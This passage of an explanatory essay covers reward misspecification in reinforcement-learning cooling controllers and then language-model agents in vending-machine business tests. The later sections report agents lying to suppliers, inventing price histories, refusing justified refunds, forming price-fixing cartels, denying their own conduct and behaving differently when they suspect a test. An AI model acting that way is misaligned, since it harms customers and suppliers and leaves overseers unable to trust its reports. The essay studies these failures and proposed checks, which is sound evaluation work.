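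Two years later, Google let a system control the cooling directly at several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that savings rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. That figure is relative to the centres' own past performance, so other changes there may account for part of it.

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, worked on the fans and water valves of a large server floor. They wanted temperatures and air pressures close to their upper limits, but not above them, for as little power and water as possible. Their controller plans a few steps ahead and minimises the total of

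$$\sum_s q_s\,(x_s - x_s^{\text{target}})^2 + \sum_c r_c\,(u_c - u_c^{\min})^2$$

Here each $x_s$ is a measured temperature or pressure, each $u_c$ is a fan speed or valve opening, and $q_s$ and $r_c$ are weights. The formula differs from the goal because it penalizes half a degree too cold as much as half a degree too warm, although the danger to servers is overheating. An engineer can allow for this by setting the target a little below the true limit.

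The squared penalty for using fans and valves also differs from what they cost to run. When the new controller and the old ones aimed for the same temperatures and pressures, the new one did 18 percent better by the formula but only 6 percent better in dollars. A version that directly controlled the air in front of the servers saved about 9 percent. These comparisons are based on about a day of running each new version.

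Lazic and colleagues used past data to set the equipment limits. They kept every fan and valve within a range known to be safe and restricted how much each could change in 30 seconds, because sudden changes can wear out the hardware. Within those limits, the controller varied the settings at random for three hours to learn their effects.

### Why saving energy alone would switch the cooling off

Google and DeepMind published a trial in ordinary buildings with Trane, which supplies building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward as minus the energy that the chiller plant uses in each five-minute step. As with the support centre's wage bill, the highest possible score is zero, and turning everything off would achieve it.

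The permitted settings don't fully prevent the controller from saving energy by cooling too little. It has to keep at least one pump and one cooling tower running, but it may choose zero chillers, because in cold weather the plant can cool the water without them. On a hot afternoon, a limit on the result, such as a maximum water temperature of 45°F (7°C), rules out zero chillers. The limit is necessary because, according to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, the controller can save energy by reducing any comfort that the reward leaves out.

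Trane's engineers and the buildings' managers helped draw up 59 limits on settings and 24 on results. The software can guarantee the limits on settings by never proposing a forbidden setting, but it has to predict whether the results will stay within their limits. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and predicts their effects over the next 15 minutes. It discards any that it predicts will break a limit and usually picks the one that should use the least energy.

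Luo and colleagues considered putting penalties in the reward instead, but found it very hard to get anyone to give specific values. A learned penalty like Meituan's would remove the need for those values, but somebody would still have to state the limit.

The trials took place at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's existing rules alternated daily for three months at each site, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller cut energy use by 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. This is better evidence than Google's before-and-after figures. Trane had already tuned its rules, so savings at an average plant might be larger. But the trials avoided the year's most extreme weather, and the controller saved less when it was hot and demand was high. *A Survey of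 Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

### What came to light on site

Some of the limits contradicted each other, so at times the software discarded every combination of settings. Control then went back to Trane's rules while engineers looked for the conflict. Other limits were too strict. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the two controllers' decisions, and several times they found the old controller doing something useful that the new one was not allowed to do. Some limits used different units from the sensors they referred to.

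The controller's predictions also covered only 15 minutes, which was too short for deciding whether to turn off a chiller. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the others must be able to provide enough cooling for that long. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules for this decision by hand instead of leaving it to the learned model.

At one plant, the chillers' own sensors read 2°F higher than the main water sensor. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main sensor to exactly its 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but that is true only if the main sensor is accurate, because the limit applies to its reading rather than to the water's actual temperature.

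Most of these problems came from incorrect limits rather than missing ones, perhaps because missing limits are harder to notice. The controller stops within minutes if two limits conflict, but if one is missing, it keeps running and may even save more energy while a pump wears out over a year. A three-month trial would probably not reveal that wear.

### Cooling for AI in 2025 and 2026

According to GeekWire's *Fresh off $50M round, this Seattle startup cuts data center cooling energy*, Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's accounts, now runs Phaidra, a Seattle company whose cooling agents use reinforcement learning. Its newer customers run AI chips, thousands of which can go from idle to full power within seconds. Ordinary controllers react only when the coolant warms up, three to five minutes later, so operators overcool their centres as a precaution. Phaidra (2026) reports that its agent,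 which monitors the chips' power use instead, cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent in live tests. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending the agent to all its liquid-cooled data centres.

These are a vendor's own claims, and they concern overshoots rather than energy use. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21 percent that Zhan and colleagues reported from a working data centre in 2025. A pilot in the United Arab Emirates will test Phaidra's agents at several sites (Zawya's *UAE Ministry of Energy and Infrastructure, Khazna, and Agility announce pilot*).

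The goal has also shifted. Phaidra advertises that the power its agents save can run more chips. A data centre at the limit of its grid connection would use as much electricity as before but do more computing with it. The cooling settings might be the same as if the goal were to use less energy, but the electricity bill would be higher.

### Three ways for a limit to be missing

The best way to look for a missing limit depends on who knows about it.

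| Who knows the limit | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on site, but nobody wrote it down | Keep the clinic cool when the shops are shut | Showing managers concrete situations |
| Only specialists | Don't restart a chiller within two hours | Interviews, past data, comparison with existing rules |
| Nobody yet | Keep cooling in reserve for chips that all start at once | Caution in unfamiliar conditions, monitoring, a way back |

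Luo and colleagues observe that managers can easily say whether a particular situation is acceptable but find it very difficult to list all the unacceptable ones in advance. An engineer can therefore run the draft reward in a simulator and show managers the plans that score best. Managers will object to a plan that leaves the clinic at 30°C. This works less well for chillers, because a plan that restarts them every ten minutes looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how that affects the machine.

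The existing system often still follows specialist limits, even if the person who programmed it has left. Luo and colleagues compared the new controller with the existing one to find limits that were too strict, but the comparison can also reveal missing ones. If the new controller does something that the old rules never do, an engineer should find out why. Sometimes there is no good reason, as when Google's system saved energy by using winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which amazed one of the operators.

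Neither method finds a limit that nobody knows about. A simulator contains only the effects its engineers put in, and past data cover only past conditions. Demand in Google's data centres tended to be fairly stable, as Luo and colleagues note, so an engineer there had little reason to require a reserve for sudden jumps before AI training made them routine.

### Gaps in contracts

Contracts have the same gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or rotten peas. Economists have several explanations for such omissions, and most of them apply to cooling. People can't think of every case, and writing them all down takes more work than it is worth. Some things, such as wear inside a pump, are too hard to measure. Sometimes people deliberately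 leave a question open until they know more, as Google did when it restricted its controller to a narrow range of settings and planned to widen it later.

Courts and custom fill such gaps for a farmer, as they do for a person carrying boxes past a vase. The controller in Luo and colleagues' trial had 83 limits, and neither courts nor custom could add another to its calculations.

The comparison is imperfect because a supplier may demand money to accept new terms, while Trane's engineers could change a limit without negotiating with the controller. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that a machine has no interests of its own at the outset, but reply that once it pursues the written reward, it works against its designers wherever that reward and their wishes differ. Being able to change limits easily is still an advantage with a cooling controller that can't resist correction, but only after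 someone has noticed such a difference.

A controller is also less isolated than the argument suggests, because the building's own control system checks each command and can change it, and operators can take over. But the automatic checks rely on another written list of limits, so only the operators can judge a case that no one listed.

Custom can't supply every missing limit either. A court deciding how often a chiller may restart, for example, would ask an engineer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn, which they present as a research programme rather than a tested method. Such machines could protect the clinic's patients, but would do much less to protect the chillers.

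They also borrow the idea that when a contract can't cover an agent's most important decisions, it may be best to sell the agent the firm, so that the agent bears all the consequences. The equivalent for a controller is a reward that includes repair bills, failed servers and lost tenants, which would give it a reason to avoid wear that no limit covers. But such events are rare and happen long after the decisions that cause them, so a controller that collects about 300 data points a day would learn from them very slowly.

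### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a system should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition. They assume that designers test their rewards in some set of situations and tend to write ones that work well there:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

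$V$ is the average true reward that a system would earn in the test situations by following the written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing a reward that makes $V$ high. The computer then works backwards from the written reward to calculate how probable each possible true reward is. If two possible true rewards would lead to the same behaviour in every test, the method treats them as equally likely.

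Suppose an engineer tests a cooling reward only in dry months, and it has no term for humidity. On a damp day, Plan A saves $10 with normal humidity. Plan B saves $20 but makes the air more humid than in any test. The tests don't show whether this matters, so the extra humidity might do $16 of harm, do nothing or bring $16 of benefit:

| | Humidity harmful | No effect | Humidity helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
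| Plan A | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Plan B | $4 | $20 | $36 |

A system that takes the reward literally chooses Plan B. So does one that averages the three possibilities, because the harm and the benefit cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the system choose the plan with the best worst case, which is Plan A.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer's maps contained no lava, but 5 percent of the squares on the test maps did. Robots that optimised the reward as written often drove through the lava, while robots that used the new method largely avoided it. The new method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers describing each square. Every version did much worse when software first sorted the squares into the familiar types of terrain, because the software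 could mistake lava for a target.

The same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, and it makes the cooling system give up $10 whenever humidity turns out to be harmless. The method requires heavy computation even for a small grid. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum and that designers make random rather than systematic mistakes. No human designer took part in the experiment. For a cooling plant, the most serious restriction is that the data must reflect whatever is unfamiliar. Without a humidity sensor, the data would show no difference between the two plans except their savings.

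### Penalising side effects

Another idea is to subtract points for every change that the task doesn't require. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield object that the right amount of disturbance depends on the context. A cooling plant is a clear example, because its purpose is to change temperatures. The designer also has to choose a baseline for measuring change. If the baseline is the plant's present state, the controller loses points for responding to a heatwave. If it is what would happen if the controller did nothing, keeping the servers from overheating counts as a large side effect.

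Lazic and colleagues' limit on how fast fans and valves can move is a modest approach that works. It protects the equipment without a list of everything that could break, but it slows the response. If a valve may open by 2 percentage points every 30 seconds, going from 30 to 80 percent takes twelve and a half minutes. That is acceptable when demand changes slowly, but much too slow for AI chips.

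### Staying close to known practice

Luo and colleagues' controller makes each prediction with ten neural networks and adds a margin based on how much they disagree. Suppose the networks predict that one plan will use 100 kWh, with a standard deviation of 2, and that a less familiar plan will use 95 kWh, with a standard deviation of 8. If the margin is one standard deviation, the controller compares 102 kWh with 103 kWh and picks the familiar plan. It adds the same kind of margin when it checks predicted temperatures against their limits. Google's system likewise rejects actions in which it has low confidence.

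Keeping a controller close to familiar practice rules out any savings that lie beyond it, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google's narrow range gives up some of these. It also limits what the controller can learn. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on the old data learned to ignore those settings. Luo and colleagues ended up training only on data from the new controller, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules. In about 5 percent of its decisions, the controller favours promising plans for which the networks' predictions differ, instead of avoiding them, because it would otherwise never learn whether they work.

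The margin also covers only the quantities that the networks predict. If they don't predict pump wear, all ten may give the same energy estimate for a plan that wears out a pump. The method catches an unlisted harm only when unusual settings cause it.

Even so, existing practice seems to be a better starting point than a carefully shaped reward. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports on a system that first learned to imitate existing control, with software then correcting its unsafe actions. The system broke temperature limits far less often than reward shaping did and still saved substantial power.

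### Fallbacks and human approval

If Luo and colleagues' controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or found no permitted action, Trane's rules took over. Either company could also switch it off by hand, and in every case a person at Trane had to switch it back on. Google's system has a similar arrangement and makes the handover gradual.

This requires a safe fallback. Turning a cooling plant off is not safe, so the firm has to keep the old rules in working order for as long as it uses the new controller. The automatic triggers respond only to listed limits. For anything else, a person has to notice the problem, and if a chiller has been damaged by then, going back to the old rules doesn't repair it.

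Asking a person to approve every action could catch more dangers, including ones that nobody had listed. Google's first system worked this way, and its operators complained about the effort. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and reviewing each one for a minute would take a person almost five hours. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) adds that operators would be reluctant to trust an optimiser whose reasoning they can't see. Approval also gives little protection when the person giving it can't follow the reasoning.

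A firm could require an operator's approval only for unusual settings. If these came up as often as exploratory decisions do for Luo and colleagues' controller, which are 5 percent of the total, the operator would have about 14 to review each day. But the controller has to decide within a minute, so it would need to keep using familiar settings until the operator replied. The operator would also need to know enough about chillers to tell a clever use of winter air from a mistake.

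## Simulated vending machines: a profit goal given in words

Luo and colleagues' cooling controller had a reward function and 83 written limits. A firm that puts a language-model agent in charge of a shop may give it only a goal in ordinary words, so the agent's earlier training determines how it handles whatever the goal leaves out. Researchers often study this by having agents run vending machines, because they are about the smallest businesses with suppliers, customers and prices.

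### One machine for one year

*Vending-Bench 2* is a test from Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco. A model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for wholesalers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries come late, and a supplier it relies on may go out of business. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

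The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the run. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely" on that balance, and told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise it. Closing down, which scored best at the support centre, doesn't work here because the location costs $2 a day. An agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days, and Andon Labs ends the run once the agent has missed the fee for more than ten days in a row.

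Refusing refunds can improve the score, though. Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and day of the week among the factors that affect sales, but not how the agent treated earlier customers. If refusing a refund doesn't reduce later sales, paying a $3 refund just lowers the score by $3.

Even if refusals drove customers away, the deadline would limit the lost profit. Suppose each customer brings in $1 of profit a week, and one refused customer in five never returns. A refusal then costs an average of 20 cents a week for the rest of the year. With 40 weeks left, the loss is $8, so an agent that maximizes only its balance pays the refund, but it refuses once fewer than 15 weeks remain.

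### What the models did in 2026

Andon Labs also runs an "Arena", in which several models operate vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. The balances below come from runs in which each model worked alone, while the price agreements come from shared markets.

| Model | Reported in | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | $8,018 | Unpaid refund, invented quotes, price agreement |
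| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Price agreements |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Well below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Price agreements, a lie to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored complaints, price agreements |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | Lies to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
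| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | Lies to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | Lies to suppliers, refused refunds, no price agreements |

Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never sent it. According to Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes in its review of the year and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. It also got a 40 percent discount from a supplier after claiming to be a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it was also buying from competitors. Inc. quotes another email in which the model claimed that other distributors were offering chips for 50 to 80 cents, but Andon Labs found no such offers.

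Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement in the Arena and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

An invented example shows how much such an agreement can add to a balance. Two machines sell water that costs them $1 a bottle. Every day 100 people buy from the cheaper machine, or half from each if the prices are equal. If the agents undercut each other until both charge $1.10, each makes $5 a day. If they agree on $3 and everyone still buys, each makes $100 a day. Together the agents make $190 more a day, all of it paid by the customers, whose losses appear in neither agent's score.

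Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and that the company found none of their other deception or power-seeking. Opus 4.8 also earned much less, but most of the reasons were unrelated to honesty. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also often left the machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

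The model did better when Andon Labs limited how much it could reason. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its history more often and forgot more. Weak bargaining is the one cause that may be connected with honesty. Opus 4.7, whose tactics included deceptive negotiation, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

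Fable 5 was a partial step back, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted less, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote to other agents about six times as often as Opus 4.8, though the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high.

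Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. Another possible explanation is that people always write about insurance fraud as a crime, whereas talk about "stabilising" a market often sounds respectable.

Opus 5 set a record in July, but it beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than the margin of about $2,000 that Andon Labs gives for its average. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In the Arena it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of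 deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That can be true despite the model's conduct in the test, since a model may be honest in most conversations and still lie to a supplier when the goal is a bank balance.

### Whether dishonesty pays

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied. So a good score doesn't require dishonesty, but dishonesty could still help, because Astra may be better at everything else.

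Individual lies can clearly save money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each. It asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. On 1,000 cans, that lie would save $350. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's charges.

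Models also get prices wrong by mistake, and Andon Labs tries not to count those errors as lies. It calls a false statement a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule probably leaves out some real lies.

Refusing refunds adds less to profit. Opus 4.6 reported saving hundreds of dollars this way in a year that it ended with about $8,000. Even if it saved $900, paying the refunds would have lowered its balance by only about 11 percent, and a manager who knew that might well have chosen to pay them.

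### Agents that pay for their own thinking

Andon Labs doesn't subtract the cost of running a model from the model's score. It reports that a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. A firm would have good reason to include this cost in the goal, but the agent's score would then drop when it spends more computation on a decision.

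Soltes and Jung (2026), at Harvard Business School, studied 20 models, alone and in shared markets. Their instructions did not order or forbid misconduct. When they charged the agents for their own thinking, the agents dismissed refund requests without reading them.

The agent has to pay for reading a complaint before it knows whether the complaint is justified. Suppose half of all complaints are justified, a refund costs $3, and an unhappy customer who gets one brings in $3.20 of profit that the firm would otherwise lose. Reading a complaint and paying if it is justified then earns the firm an average of

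$$0.5 \times (3.20 - 3.00) - r$$

where $r$ is the cost of reading. If reading is free, the agent gains 10 cents per complaint and should read them all. If reading costs more than 10 cents, it should delete them all.

This price is plausible. If a run has 3,000 to 6,000 messages, Astra's fees work out to 14 to 27 cents per message, and Sol's to about 2 or 3 cents. Under the same written goal, Astra would ignore every customer in this example, while Sol would read every complaint.

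An agent that refuses a complaint after reading it at least leaves a reason a manager can check. If it deletes the complaint unread, the record doesn't show whether the customer was right. The firm could avoid this by using a separate budget to pay for the time spent on complaints, so that ignoring a customer doesn't raise the agent's score.

### A real shop that gave too much away

In March and April 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows that the agent's instructions told it to "generate profits" by stocking the machine with popular products from wholesalers, in a sentence that also appears in the later benchmark. This agent failed by being too generous. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave away some goods for free. Anthropic suspected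 that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

A second trial, in December 2025, went wrong in a similar way. The Wall Street Journal let one agent run a kiosk in its offices while another acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

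The failures in the two settings imply that the agents gave too much weight to people's interests in one and too little in the other. An agent that gives a colleague a $2 drink acts as if pleasing that person were worth at least $2 to the firm, while one that refuses a justified $3 refund acts as if treating the customer fairly were worth less than $3. Neither figure appears in the instruction to "generate profits", so a manager who reads only the instruction can't tell which kind of agent the firm has.

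The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The benchmark's models were newer and were also told that only the bank balance counts. The customers differed too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than $14,000 in sales. Customers could request products and place special orders by writing to the agents on Slack, a workplace chat service, which gave anyone who enjoys testing an AI plenty of chances to talk it into a bad deal.

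A firm that corrects only the first failure may cause the second. After losing money on free drinks, a manager could add an instruction that only the year-end balance matters. That would give the agent a reason to stop handing out discounts, but also to refuse refunds. A narrower instruction, such as "no discounts above 10 percent, and refund every faulty product", would address the free drinks and protect customers.

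### Twelve models under performance targets

Vending machines involve small sums and a single type of business. In December 2025, Li, Fung and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules to reach a performance target. Violation rates across the 12 models tested ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 percent.

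Each task has two versions. In the mandated version, a direct instruction pressures the agent to break the rule, so the task mainly tests obedience. In the incentivised version, the agent has only a target to reach, and any decision to break the rule is its own. A firm that gives an agent the goal "keep on-time deliveries above 98 percent" creates the second situation, even if no one there would want delivery records falsified.

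The two versions need different fixes. If an agent breaks rules only when told to, the firm should control who may instruct it. If it breaks them to reach a target, the firm has to change the target or check how the agent reaches it.

When the researchers later asked models to assess their own actions, some judged them unethical, so a lack of moral knowledge can't explain all the violations. The result also suggests an inexpensive check, in which a second copy of the model, with no target of its own, reviews proposed actions. The check would miss anything the model doesn't recognise as wrong, and a reviewer that sees only the agent's reports may not detect a false record.

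A rate of 0.0 percent shows that a target doesn't make every model cheat. The model might still cheat in other ways, because the tasks cover only some of the dishonest ways to reach a target.

### Objections to these tests

One objection is that Andon Labs asks for the ruthlessness it gets. A capable person told to do "whatever it takes" in a business game would probably bluff too, and nobody would think worse of them. The objection has some force, because by saying that only the balance counts, Andon Labs tells the agent to ignore the implied terms that normally come with a job.

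But it doesn't excuse everything. Andon Labs accepts asking for a low price as normal negotiation and objects only when an agent invents a price history. A sales manager who told staff to do "whatever it takes" wouldn't expect them to treat that as permission to fix prices, which is a crime in the United States. Soltes and Jung's instructions didn't order misconduct, yet in the incentivised tasks a target was enough to produce it.

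The models may also misbehave because they know the people in the simulation aren't real. Some clearly suspect this. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". TechRepublic rightly cautions that the results for Opus 5 don't prove how it would behave in a live business.

The suspicion can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what punishment the simulation might contain, and turned down one offer to collude because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cited ethics and integrity. A model that behaves well because it expects a test to catch it may behave worse in a business where it expects no scrutiny. So the simulation could make models seem either worse or better than they are in practice. An agent in a real shop might also wrongly conclude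 that its customers are simulated.

Models differ so much that any general verdict is risky. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from the same company, and both joined the results in September 2026. Astra never lied, but Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers. Sol reaches 93 percent of Astra's balance at about an eighth of the running cost, so a firm that tests Astra and later switches to Sol to save money would be relying on a test of a different model. Newer models also aren't consistently better or worse. Within four months, Anthropic's models went from fixing prices occasionally (Opus 4.8) to doing or proposing it in every Arena game (Opus 5) to rejecting it every time (Opus 5.5).

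### What a written rule can change

Adding "don't fix prices" to the instructions would at least remove the excuse that no rule forbids it. In one Arena run, Opus 4.8 reasoned about whether coordinating prices might get it reported. It noted that nothing marked this as against the rules, called it a business strategy, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. In the run where it reasoned that a rule probably existed, it declined to coordinate prices. These two passages of reasoning are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that the presence of a rule matters for this model.

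A rule may be less effective with Fable 5. In one run, the model ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it to a competitor under the name "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". A prohibition is therefore safer if it describes the action in terms that software can check. "Don't discuss prices with competitors" is easier to enforce than "compete fairly", because a filter can block emails to competitors about prices.

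Firms can check for some lies in the same way. Before an agent sends an email, software could compare every price the email attributes to a supplier with that supplier's quotes and invoices. The claim that a current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda would fail this check, since the invoice showed $1.35.

For refunds, a firm could change the score as well as the rules. If it subtracts every unpaid justified refund from the final balance, the agent gets the same score whether or not it pays a $3 refund. The firm should therefore subtract slightly more than the amount owed, so that paying gives the higher score. Someone other than the agent also has to decide which claims are justified, or the agent can keep its score high by rejecting every claim.

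Each of these fixes covers only the behavior it names, as with the missing limits in a cooling plant. Improving one behavior may do little to improve the others. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it kept inventing price histories and refusing refunds.
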